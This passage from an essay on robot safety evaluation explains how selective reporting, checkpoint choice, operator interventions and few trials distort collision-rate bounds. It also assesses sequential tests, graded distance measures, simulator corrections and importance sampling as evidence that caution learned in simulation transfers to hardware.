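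The bound happens to be true here, since the real rate is 10%, but the method no longer guarantees the stated confidence level. A policy with a violation rate of 26% has a 5% chance of a clean session in one attempt and a 14% chance in three, so the bound is wrong nearly three times as often as it should be. If the lab keeps running sessions until it gets a clean one, the bound is worthless, because any policy that sometimes misses the box will eventually produce a clean session.

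Hiding the other sessions lets the lab write "we observed no violations", but it doesn't lower the upper bound on the violation rate. Thirty trials of this policy contain three violations on average, which gives an upper bound of 24%, slightly lower than the 26% from the ten trials without violations.

A lab may say that the first two of its three sessions were debugging and that it fixed something after each. If the fixes changed the policy, it is correct to restart the count. But if they made no difference, all three sessions sampled the same policy. A third session without failures looks the same in both cases, so readers can judge only if the paper reports all three sessions and what changed between them.

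Restarting the count after every violation favors the policy even more. Over 30 trials, the policy with a 10% violation rate has an 87% chance of passing the box ten times in a row without a violation at some point.

Early stopping can also distort a record that includes every trial. Suppose a lab wants to show a violation rate below 26% and calculates the ordinary 95% bound after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials, stopping as soon as the bound falls below 26%. A policy whose true rate is 26% will pass about 10% of the time, twice the permitted 5%, because the bound is designed for a fixed number of trials and the lab gives the policy five chances to pass. Some sequential tests account for repeated checks, such as the one for ranking policies in *AnyRank* (2026).

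### Choosing the checkpoint, the scene or the rule afterwards

Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, describe the prevailing practice as testing several checkpoints and deploying the one with the highest success rate. The choice of checkpoint can matter a good deal on hardware, according to *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robotics competition.

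Picking the checkpoint with the best score is sensible engineering, but it is a mistake to report the score used to pick it. If a lab runs ten trials on each of 20 checkpoints, all with a true violation rate of 10%, about seven will show no violations. The lab will pick one of those seven and may believe it has found an unusually safe policy.

Reporting only the best result also inflates success rates. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the published evaluation of one data-selection method takes the maximum over 20 checkpoints with 50 simulated runs each. If all 20 had a true success rate of 80% and their results were independent, the best would score about 90% on average.

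Xu and colleagues also show how a reporting choice can reverse a finding. They trained policies on a simulated task, either with all 300 demonstrations or with only the shortest 225. At first they reported each policy's best checkpoint, based on 50 runs, and the shorter demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested the final checkpoint of the same training runs 200 times, and success was 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the shorter ones. A second type of policy showed the same reversal, from a gain of nearly seven points to a loss of one.

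They changed the checkpoint rule, the number of runs and the random seed for the test scenes all at once, so we can't isolate the effect of choosing the best checkpoint. That choice can't fully explain the change in scores, because the best checkpoint never scores below the final one on the same runs, yet the score for training on all the data rose when they switched to the final checkpoint. Some of the original ten-point gain, measured over 50 runs, was presumably luck. They recommend either naming the checkpoint in advance or retesting the chosen one on new runs.

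Running new trials fully corrects for selecting a lucky checkpoint, but not for selecting an easy scene. A lab might test the box in four positions, with ten trials each, and report only the position with the fewest violations. If the true violation rate is 10% in every position, there is an 82% chance that at least one position will show no violations. Ten new trials in that position would probably include a violation. But if the policy is safer with the box on the left, new trials there will also go well, and the reported violation rate will be too low for the other positions.

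A lab can also change the safety rule after seeing the results. If it planned a force limit of 20 newtons and then measured one contact at 23, it might decide that 25 is more realistic. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues do something similar openly in their method for testing age-estimation software. They set the decision threshold just above the highest age the software assigned to any under-age person in the test, which guarantees that the software passes. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than a threshold fixed beforehand would, and suggest that developers could be asked to specify one in advance.

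### Dropping trials as faults

Three violations in 20 trials give an upper bound of about 34% on the violation rate. If the lab decides that all three were hardware faults and drops those trials, it can report zero violations in 17 trials, and the bound falls to about 16%.

Leaving out a run is sometimes justified because the failure shouldn't count against the learning algorithm. In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) used a real arm that stopped after every fourth run because its control software lost a connection, and they never found out why.

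But a lab normally investigates a trial because something went wrong in it. Dropped camera frames are easy to find in a log after a collision, and nobody reads the logs of the clean trials. If the lab did read them, it might find dropped frames in all three violating trials and in four of the 17 clean ones. Applying the exclusion evenly would then leave 0 violations in 13 trials, with a bound of 21%. But the arm would have hit the box in three of the seven trials with dropped frames and in none of the other 13, which makes dropped frames a plausible cause of collisions, and the robot will presumably keep dropping frames in use. The exclusion might be fair in a study of the policy alone, but the 34% bound from all 20 trials is more relevant to the safety of a person standing next to the robot.

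Lynnerup and colleagues left one of their own training runs out of the statistics. It had failed for an unknown reason, and they assumed it was an outlier. That run's setting had one of the two highest averages for its algorithm, so the exclusion may have mattered. They disclosed the exclusion and plotted the failed run, so readers can judge the decision for themselves.

### How far has anyone measured this?

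Complaints about selective video in robotics are easier to find than measurements of it. Sankaran and Knepper (2019), in *Usability Squared*, wrote that robotics research often relies on "proof by video", with "a cherry-picked short sample of footage" as the evidence. They also complained of undocumented patches and simplifying assumptions that labs pass on by word of mouth. Their account carries some weight because they are roboticists describing their own field, but they did not measure how common these practices are. Rosen and colleagues give examples but do not estimate a rate.

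A missing trial count does not show that a lab hid runs. Where *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found no count in a paper, the researchers may have run ten trials, included all ten in their results and forgotten to state the number.

The replication by Lynnerup and colleagues comes closer to measuring this effect on hardware. An earlier team had tried 30 random settings of two learning algorithms on a robot arm that had to reach target points, and reported one score per setting. Lynnerup and colleagues took the top five settings for each algorithm and ran each ten times on a real arm of the same type. Nine of the ten averages were lower than the original score. The largest drop was from 150 to 87.

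This result would be expected if the top five of the 30 settings did well partly by luck. Other explanations are possible, such as differences between the two labs' robots, and the replicators conclude only that a single run is a poor guide to the range of results. The scores measure how well the arm reached its targets, and the original team disclosed that it had tried 30 settings. The result therefore suggests how much selection can inflate a score on a real robot, but not how often anyone conceals that selection.

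The firmer numbers on selective reporting come from outside robotics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned any experimental result, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. In psychology, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison of 152 standard papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Results were positive in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports, though part of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. Robotics is probably subject to the same pressures, but that is an inference from other fields.

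### Publication bias, and the operator's hand on the stop button

Selection can also happen when every published paper reports all its trials. Publication bias means that whether a result gets published depends on how it came out. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) traces the term to Theodore Sterling in 1959. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes ten teams that try the same promising idea. The two teams that find it works publish their results, and the other eight do not.

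Suppose ten labs each run ten trials of a policy with a true violation rate of 10%. About three or four of them will see no violations. If only those labs publish, a reader who pools their results has 30 or 40 trials without a violation, which gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate of about 9.5% or 7%. Both bounds are below the true rate, so pooling the papers makes the reader more confident of something false, even though each paper is accurate.

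Safety results are especially sensitive to the choice of which runs to report because people intervene in trials. When the arm swings towards the box or somebody's hand, the operator presses the emergency stop or catches the bowl. The operator is right to intervene, but the trial then has no outcome, and researchers must assign one. The table shows the options for 20 trials in which the operator stopped the arm four times and saw no contact in the other 16.

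| How the lab scores the four stops | Reported result | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No violation, because nothing was touched | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| Void, so excluded | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Violation, because contact looked imminent | 4 of 20 | 40% |

The first two versions let the lab report a clean record. The third probably overstates the danger, since some of those swings would have missed. A lab could avoid the argument by reporting stops in a separate column, or by counting "contact or stop" as the violation.

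Interventions and publication bias also reinforce each other. If two labs test an identical policy, but only one has an operator quick enough to stop the robot before it dents a box, that lab's clean record will be easier to publish. The published results therefore partly reflect how quickly operators react.

Several recent papers call for this information. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) says that the work a success rate conceals includes repeating trials and stopping or recovering the robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends reporting human assistance separately. One sentence is enough to do so. For example, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested each policy 120 times per task on two robots not used in training, and states that all of those trials ran without human intervention.

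### Complete logs and preregistration

The simplest defence against selective reporting is to account for every attempt. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested how a simulated robot arm copes with deliberate faults, and audited all 169 pilot attempts as well as reporting the main experiment. Of the pilot attempts, 99 never reached the simulator: 70 ended in network or software errors, 26 hit the usage limit of a commercial language model, and three stopped before the first step. The other 70 attempts ran on a local model, and 20 of them succeeded.

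That is a success rate of 29% or 12%, depending on the denominator. Joy can defend the higher figure because all 99 exclusions happened before the arm moved, so the arm's performance could not have influenced them. That defense would not cover the three collisions reclassified as faults. Joy's work involves no hardware, but a physical lab could keep the same log with a numbered sheet and a camera that is always on. Publishing the footage would also let outsiders check the scoring.

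Besides logging what they did, researchers can preregister what they intend to do by writing down the test, the number of trials and the criteria for passing, with a timestamp, before the data exist. The appendix to *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a paper on how robots weigh their sensors, lists every registered test with its verdict, which is unusual. On 24 September the researchers registered a test of whether a formula could predict a policy's success rate. The test failed, with predictions off by 29 percentage points on average. Three hours after registering it, they registered a revised version with a fixed training procedure and 14 new configurations, which passed with an average error of 11 points. If they had published only the second test, readers could not have known that it was a second attempt.

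A preregistered study can change its plan and disclose the change. *ElevateHead* (2026) reports postponing the real-robot test, leaving out the demonstrations recorded before the postponement, and using one external camera instead of two because of a hardware limit. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) discloses adding two stopping rules after the first five robot variants had run. These rules ended work on two variants before their evaluation. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) numbers its amendments. A timer reset the scene partway through long trials, so one amendment, registered before the runs it applied to, added a second success rate that counted only successes before the reset.

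Preregistration has limits. A timestamp in a lab's private files proves nothing to outsiders, and a lab can register a test, dislike the result and never publish it. Preregistration also can't settle every judgement in advance, because nobody can foresee every hardware fault, such as all the ways a gripper can come loose. Blinding helps with the judgements that remain. In the hardware tests for *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the researchers ran all the competing policies from each starting arrangement in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was running. A blinded operator can still void a trial wrongly, but the lab's preference for one policy can't influence that decision.

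## Can simulation, graded measures or better test design make up for few trials?

A complete log stops a lab from overstating what its 20 trials show, but it doesn't add trials. Running more is often unattractive because, as the position paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out, testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, slow and costly. Roboticists have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each physical trial, or to replace some trials with simulated ones. These methods save trials when labs compare how well two policies perform a task, but they help much less with rare violations.

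### Tests that may stop early

A lab that plans 50 trials per policy for an ordinary significance test has to run all 50, even if the answer looks obvious after 15. If it checks the result as it goes and stops when the result looks favorable, it will get too many false positives. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks in advance, so the lab can stop early without this problem.

N-SCORE, the test proposed in *Beyond Binary Success*, works like a series of bets. The lab starts with an evidence score of 1. It runs each policy once and multiplies the score by

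1 + ξ × (result of the new policy − result of the baseline)

Each result lies between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the lab sets before it sees the pair. For collisions, a trial could count as 1 without contact and 0 with contact. At a stake of 0.5, the score grows by half if only the baseline hits the box, and halves if only the safety-trained policy does. If both hit it or neither does, the score doesn't change. Once the score reaches 20, the lab can stop and conclude that the safety-trained policy is better.

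The threshold of 20 comes from the permitted false-positive rate of 5%, or 1 in 20. If the safety-trained policy is no better, the bets don't favour the lab, so the score can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If that chance were higher, a lab that always stopped at 20 would finish with an average score above the starting score of 1. The lab can therefore check the score after every pair, stop early or add trials it hadn't planned, and its false-positive rate will still be at most 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

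The test has at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that is no better than the baseline. The paper's theorem instead gives 5% as the limit on the chance that an approved policy is no better, which doesn't follow. That chance also depends on what share of the policies a lab tests are real improvements.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that handles only yes-or-no results. The lab chooses a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the 5% error allowance evenly over them. It then calculates whether the lab may stop at each possible pair of success counts. The number of trials needed depends heavily on the difference between the two policies' success rates.

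| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials per condition before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill, real robot | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, real robot | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The spill and carrot tests compare one policy under two sets of conditions, and the other two compare different policies. The cube test used a stricter error limit of 1%. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the lab would have to allow up to 500 trials to settle the question for the carrot task. STEP's advertised saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 578 for an older sequential method.

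The N-SCORE team checked its test on more than 4,500 physical runs that other groups had already collected. The paper's headline saving of up to 70% over a fixed-size test comes from simulation, where the test needed 598 runs instead of 2,000. On five physical tasks, it needed 286 runs instead of 500, a saving of 43%. The 500 was arbitrary because the original experimenters had chosen to do 50 runs per policy and task, and a longer plan would have made the percentage saving look larger. All of these results concern how well the robot did its task, not violations.

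When violations are rare, most pairs of trials leave the evidence score unchanged because neither policy touches the box. Suppose the baseline hits it in 40% of trials and the safety-trained policy in 2%. With a well-chosen stake, the score reaches 20 after about 15 pairs on average. If the rates are 2% and 1%, about 97% of pairs leave the score unchanged, and the lab needs around 1,700 pairs. Even at the maximum stake, a favourable pair only doubles the score, so the baseline has to hit the box at least five times before the lab can stop.

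Early stopping doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that a single policy's violation rate is below 5% if the policy never commits a violation. The best possible bet multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95 after each clean trial, so the evidence first passes the threshold of 20 at the 59th trial. The ordinary calculation also requires 59 trials.

### Measuring how close the arm came

A yes-or-no score counts a near miss and a wide pass as the same result, but recording the smallest distance in each trial preserves the difference. Graded scores already reduce the number of runs needed to compare task performance. On the five physical tasks above, STEP needed 376 runs with yes-or-no scores, while N-SCORE needed 286 using the share of steps completed.

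For violations, the gain could be much larger. Suppose that in 20 clean trials the arm passes the box at an average distance of 6 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2. The yes-or-no record gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the violation rate. If the distances follow a bell curve, contact lies three standard deviations below the average and should happen in about 0.13% of trials. The average and standard deviation are estimates from only 20 trials, and allowing for that gives a 95% upper bound of just under 2%. A lab with only yes-or-no scores would need about 150 clean trials to get a bound that low.

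The improvement depends on the lab's assumption that the bell curve holds at distances it never observed. A distribution with the same average and spread but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) gives a contact rate of 0.7%, five times as high. Twenty measurements will often fit both curves.

A separate cause of collisions would distort the estimate more. If the depth camera misjudges the box's position in 5% of trials and the arm drives straight into the box, the lab still has a 36% chance of running 20 trials without seeing this fault. The distances in those trials would not reveal the fault, and the calculated bound of 2% would be less than half the true rate. Extrapolating from near misses to contact therefore requires an argument that all collisions are extreme cases of the ordinary variation in the arm's path.

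Comparing two policies by their average distance can also give the wrong answer. Suppose one policy passes the box at an average of 6 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2, and another at an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 4. If the distances follow a bell curve, the second policy stays further away on average but hits the box in 2.3% of trials, about 17 times as often as the first. N-SCORE compares averages, so with enough trials it would rank the second policy higher. A lab could instead count passes closer than, say, 2 centimetres, which are more common than collisions. But to make a claim about collisions from a drop in near misses, the lab has to assume that training reduces both in about the same proportion.

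Some safety rules involve several quantities at once. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe a general score called robustness, which is positive when the system kept the rule and negative when it broke it. The size of the score gives the margin. In one of their examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They warn that quantities with larger numerical values can dominate the score. A robot rule that combines force in newtons with distance in metres would have this problem unless someone rescaled the units, which means deciding how many newtons are as bad as a centimetre.

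Contact force measures how severe a collision was, so it is worth recording, but it adds no information to a run of trials without collisions, because every reading is zero. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that work across several robots, reports contact force in newtons alongside the simulated collision rate. It averages the largest force in each episode over 50 episodes, which mixes how often the arm hits something with how hard. An average of 4 newtons could mean a light touch in every episode or a single 200-newton blow in one. A lab can avoid this ambiguity by listing the force of each collision.

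Another way to grade a contact is by its consequences. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) argues that counting every contact as unsafe can overstate the risk, because a robot working among household objects often has to touch things other than its target. It proposes counting events such as object damage or scene disruption, whatever caused them. This is closer to what people care about, but it makes violations even rarer, so their rate would be harder to estimate from the same number of trials.

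### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results may be wrong for the real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses a small number of physical trials to measure the simulator's error and subtract it.

Let Y be the real result in a scene, such as 1 for a collision and 0 for none, and let f be the simulated result in a matching scene. Averaged over all scenes,

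average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

This is true however bad the simulator is. The lab estimates the average of f from many simulated runs. It estimates the average of Y − f from paired trials, in which it sets up the same scene on the robot and in the simulator. It then adds the two to get the corrected estimate.

In their experiments, a robot arm picked up objects from a bank of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items. The team built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They tested whether one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, could do the same with other objects, and scored it from 0 to 1 with partial credit. On 60 objects tested both ways, the policy averaged 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Adding that correction to its average of 0.174 on 700 additional simulated objects gives a corrected estimate of about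 0.232.

The correction helps only if real and simulated results tend to rise and fall together. With n physical trials and no simulator, the variance of the estimated average is var(Y)/n, where Y is the real result. With SureSim and a very large number of simulated runs, it is close to var(Y − f)/n, where f is the simulated result. So the method helps when the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do.

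| Experiment, 60 paired trials | Correlation between real and simulated results | Variance of real results | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

These savings are useful but modest. For the tomato policy, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. Each of its 60 real results was an average over five starting positions, so the experiment used 300 physical runs.

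The extra simulated scenes must also resemble the real ones. Badithela and colleagues drew the extra objects from a separate library and removed those with no real counterpart. In the second experiment, π0 scored 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.777, below the 0.825 the robot scored in the physical trials. The extra objects may have been harder to pick up.

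The experiment in which simulation didn't reduce the number of hardware trials needed is most like a test for rare violations. In that experiment, π0 scored 0.983 on the real robot, so there were very few failures to predict, and the simulator didn't predict them. Simulated and real violation rates may agree even less well than success rates, as they did in Peng and colleagues' hardware tests.

For yes-or-no violations, the requirement is simple. Suppose the real arm hits the box in a small share p of scenes, the simulated arm in a share q, and both in a share b. The variance of the real results is about p, and the variance of the differences is about p + q − 2b. The second is smaller only if b is more than half of q, which means the real arm must hit the box in more than half of the scenes where the simulated arm does. A simulator with exactly the right collision rate can still miss this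 requirement if its collisions happen in the wrong scenes.

The simulated and physical collision counts also have to measure the same thing. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, the simulator flags a collision when its map of walkable floor cuts a movement short, even if no solid objects touched. A collision on a physical robot would be a bump, so subtracting one rate from the other would compare different events. Graded contact measures have a similar problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that how deeply a simulated hand sinks into an object depends on the softness chosen for the contact, so the measurement partly reflects a simulator setting.

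### Why a few clean pairs don't validate a simulator

Suppose a lab runs 20 paired trials and neither the real nor the simulated arm touches the box. Every difference is zero, so the correction is zero. If the simulator's violation rate over 10,000 runs is 0.1%, the corrected estimate for the robot is also 0.1%.

But 20 pairs are too few to show that the simulator rarely misses real collisions. The real collision rate is at most the share of scenes with a simulated collision, about 0.1%, plus the share with a real collision that the simulator missed. That second share could be as high as 13.9%, the upper bound after 20 pairs with no missed collision. The real collision rate could therefore be as high as 14%, which is no better than the bound from the robot trials alone. To show that the simulator misses collisions in fewer than 1% of scenes, the lab would need 299 pairs without a missed collision.

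The lab also can't validate the simulator once and reuse the correction for every policy, because each policy needs its own pairs of simulated and physical results. Zhou and colleagues compared such results for six policies and found that the simulator's error depended on the policy. One policy mostly failed to put a toy eggplant in a sink in simulation but had a high success rate on the real robot. If a simulator exaggerates the collisions of a baseline policy and misses those of a safety-trained one, it will show a benefit from training that doesn't exist on hardware.

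Results can also differ between simulators. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model that succeeded in 97.65% of its runs in one simulator but in none of 68 scenarios in another. Kim, of the company AgentAI, attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the second test also used different, industrial scenarios, so the change of simulator may explain only part of it. A conventional scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, so they could be completed.

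### Simulation as a prior

Instead of using the pairs, a Bayesian analyst might treat the simulated runs as earlier evidence about the robot. Suppose the policy violated the rule in 20 of 1,000 simulated runs and in none of 20 physical trials. If the analyst starts from a uniform prior and counts each simulated run as much as a real one, the 95% upper bound on the real violation rate is 2.8%.

The 2.8% bound looks far better than the 13% from the physical trials alone, but it was already 2.9% before those trials, so they hardly affected it. If the real violation rate were 10%, the lab would still have a 12% chance of seeing 20 clean trials and reporting 2.8%. Calculating the bound this way assumes the agreement between simulation and hardware that the physical trials were meant to test.

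The analyst can discount the simulation. If 100 simulated runs count as much as one real trial, the upper bound rises to about 10%, and if they count for nothing, it rises to about 13%. The analyst can't determine the right discount from the 20 clean trials. Records from past projects might help, if a lab had accurately measured the violation rates of many policies both in simulation and on the same kind of robot. I would find a simulation-based prior persuasive only if it were based on such records.

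### Searching for failures

A lab can look for scenes in which the policy fails instead of repeating ordinary ones. The simplest way is to stage a hazard by hand, such as by putting a box on the direct path. Corso and colleagues describe automated searches that aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate how often failures happen.

A search for failures needs a measure of whether it is getting closer to one. Random tests mostly return "no collision", which doesn't show how to change the scene. An algorithm can instead use the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle. It moves the simulated box, checks whether the arm passes closer, and keeps changing the scene in whichever direction reduces the distance. This is a good use of graded measures because the search continues until the arm hits the box, so nobody has to extrapolate from near misses. The lab can then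 set up the same scene on the real robot.

Adaptive selection also works on hardware. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a statistical model predicts how a policy will perform under untested combinations of conditions, such as object position and camera angle, and selects the next trial expected to be most informative. Over 2,331 physical trials on three tasks, this typically took at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than random testing. The aim was to map performance across conditions, which can show where failures are common.

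One collision is enough to disprove a claim that the policy never hits the box. But the share of collisions found during a search is not a violation rate, because the algorithm chose the scenes. Kim first ran a scripted controller in 10,000 simulated scenes spread evenly over eight factors, including friction, object weight and the number of obstacles, and it succeeded in 33.3% of them. The same controller succeeded in 63.9% of another 10,000 runs, which concentrated on conditions where its success rate had been between 30% and 70%. Searching where success is near 50% is also a poor way to find rare failures, because those happen in scenes where the robot nearly always succeeds.

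Importance sampling converts results from hand-picked scenes into a rate for ordinary use. It weights each trial by the frequency of its scene type in ordinary use divided by that type's frequency in the test. For example, a lab runs 100 trials and concentrates on narrow gaps between the box and the arm's path.

| Gap | Share of ordinary carries | Trials | Collisions | Weight of each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
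| Wide | 90% | 20 | 0 | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 |
| Medium | 9% | 30 | 3 | 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3 |
| Narrow | 1% | 50 | 20 | 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02 |

The arm hit the box in 23 of the 100 trials. After weighting, the estimated rate for ordinary carries is (3 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.02) / 100, or 1.3%.

If narrow gaps actually make up 5% of carries in the robot's workplace and wide ones 86%, the estimate more than doubles to 2.9%.

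The upper bound is a bigger problem. Only 20 trials had a wide gap, so the collision rate there could be as high as 13.9%. Wide gaps make up 90% of ordinary carries, so they alone could contribute 12.5 percentage points to the overall rate. One collision in a wide-gap trial would have raised the estimate by 4.5 points. If the lab had instead run 100 randomly chosen ordinary carries and seen one collision, its upper bound would have been 4.7%. Concentrating on hazards is an efficient way to find failures and compare policies, but it gave this lab a weaker bound on the overall rate because it took trials away from the scenes that everyone assumed were safe.

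That assumption makes unforeseen failures easy to miss, because a search can vary only the factors that somebody thought to include. An algorithm that moves the box and changes the weight of the bowl will never find that the arm swings into a shelf when sunlight reaches the camera, unless the simulator includes both the lighting and the shelf. Running some ordinary trials, in scenes that nobody selected for difficulty, gives the lab at least a chance of seeing such a failure.

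### Running many more trials

The most direct remedy is to reduce the human work each physical trial requires. Zhou and colleagues' automated station, AutoEval, replaces the operator with trained models. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images, classifies each trial as a success or failure from the final camera image. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, then resets the scene. The researchers estimate that a 24-hour run of about 850 episodes of opening and closing a drawer required three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for the same trials by hand.

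If 850 independent trials contained no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.35%. Three and a half days of trials without a violation would lower it to 0.1%. But repeated trials with one drawer in one room don't give independent evidence about other scenes. The robot also changed during testing. After about eight hours its motors overheated and its success rate fell, so the station now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

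AutoEval hasn't measured safety, and its design hides some of the relevant events. A picture of an open drawer doesn't show whether the arm struck the cabinet on the way. In one set of 50 runs on the sink task, many runs had a motor failure after harsh contact with the scene. The station repeated those runs and left the failed attempts out of the reported results. That is reasonable for measuring task success, but a safety test would need to count the failed attempts. The station does report to users how often the motors had to restart, which a lab could use as a crude count of hard collisions.

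Projects that share trials among laboratories deal better with the lack of variety. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes. In each of 612 comparisons, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which was which. The evaluators then ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 episodes in all, to check the ranking from the pairwise comparisons. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

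RoboArena hasn't measured violation rates either. Its evaluators give each run a progress score from 0 to 100, say which policy they preferred and explain why. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently. A policy that slows down near obstacles could therefore lose on preference. The written explanations and videos may well include collisions, which someone could count.

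Such a count would still leave out the most dangerous policies, because RoboArena screens each new policy before adding it to the pool. A trained evaluator runs the policy in a few test scenes, ready to intervene, and only policies that pass go out to the other laboratories. This protects people and equipment, but it could also exclude the baseline policy that a lab needs for comparison.

Testing on this scale is growing, although *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that the supply of robots and test environments still limits it. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes a network of more than 100 robots in the United States, Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and China, with full-time evaluators. If 100 robots each ran 14.8 trials an hour, the pace Sandhu and colleagues reported for manual testing, they could complete the 2,995 clean trials needed for a limit of 0.1% in about two hours. However,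 the robots would all have to be the same kind and run the same policy, and the network includes several kinds. Somebody would also have to score every trial for contact as well as success.

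## What evidence would support the claim that caution transferred?

If a hundred robots finished 2,995 clean trials in two hours, the results would show that the safety-trained policy rarely hits the box, but not that its caution came from simulation, because the baseline policy might rarely hit the box either. A claim of transfer compares safety training's benefit in simulation with its benefit on hardware, so it requires four measurements, one of each policy in each setting.

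### The share of caution retained

A lab needs the violation rates of the baseline policy and the safety-trained policy, each in simulation and on hardware. Subtracting the safety-trained policy's rate from the baseline's gives the reduction in each setting. Dividing the hardware reduction by the simulated one gives the share of caution that the robot retained:

retained share = (baseline rate − safety-trained rate, on hardware) / (baseline rate − safety-trained rate, in simulation)

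A share of 100% means training prevents as many violations per hundred trials on the robot as it did in simulation. A share of 0% means it makes no difference on the robot, and a negative share means it causes more violations there.

Suppose safety training cut the violation rate in simulation from 30% to 5%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 83% of the baseline's violations. The table lists some possible hardware results, and the last column shows the share of the baseline's violations that training removed.

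| Hardware result | Baseline | Safety-trained | Retained share | Baseline violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 30% | 5% | 100% | 83% |
| No transfer | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| No transfer, harmless scene | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Easier scene | 12% | 2% | 40% | 83% |
| Harder scene | 60% | 35% | 100% | 42% |

In the harmless scene, training had no effect, yet the safety-trained policy would have a 67% chance of completing 20 trials without a violation. A lab that tested only this policy could easily mistake such a result for full transfer.

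In the easier scene, the retained share is only 40%, although training removed as large a fraction of the baseline's violations as in simulation. The baseline hit the box in just 12% of trials, so even a perfect policy would have a retained share of only 48%. In the harder scene, the retained share is 100%, but the robot still hits the box in 35% of trials. Neither measure is enough alone, and readers can calculate both if a paper publishes all four rates.

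A baseline policy can have no violations even without safety training. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' test, the two pancake-flipping policies that never collided had learned only by copying demonstrations. If a lab had given one of them safety training and then reported 20 runs without a collision, the result would have shown nothing about the effect of the training.

Sometimes another part of the robot prevents the collisions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the controller that turns the policy's commands into joint movements also handles collision avoidance. On such a robot, both policies could have no collisions, and the retained share would be zero even if the safety-trained policy had kept all its caution. The lab could instead compare how often the controller changed each policy's commands to avoid a collision.

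The simulator's error may also differ between the two policies. The bound that As and colleagues prove for SPiDR averages the mismatch between simulated and real physics over the situations a particular policy gets into. A policy that steers round the box moves through different positions from one that heads straight for it, so the simulator may be accurate for one path and wrong for the other.

The ratio is meaningless unless the simulated reduction is clearly above zero. In *SafeDojo*'s simulated scenes with an obstacle across the arm's path, safety training lowered the collision rate by about 3 percentage points. If we treat the 800 episodes per policy as independent, the 95% interval is about −1 to +8 points. More hardware trials wouldn't help here, because the lab first has to show that training reduced collisions in simulation. The scenes with the obstacle near the target are a better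 starting point, since the reduction there was about 9 points, with an interval of 4 to 13.

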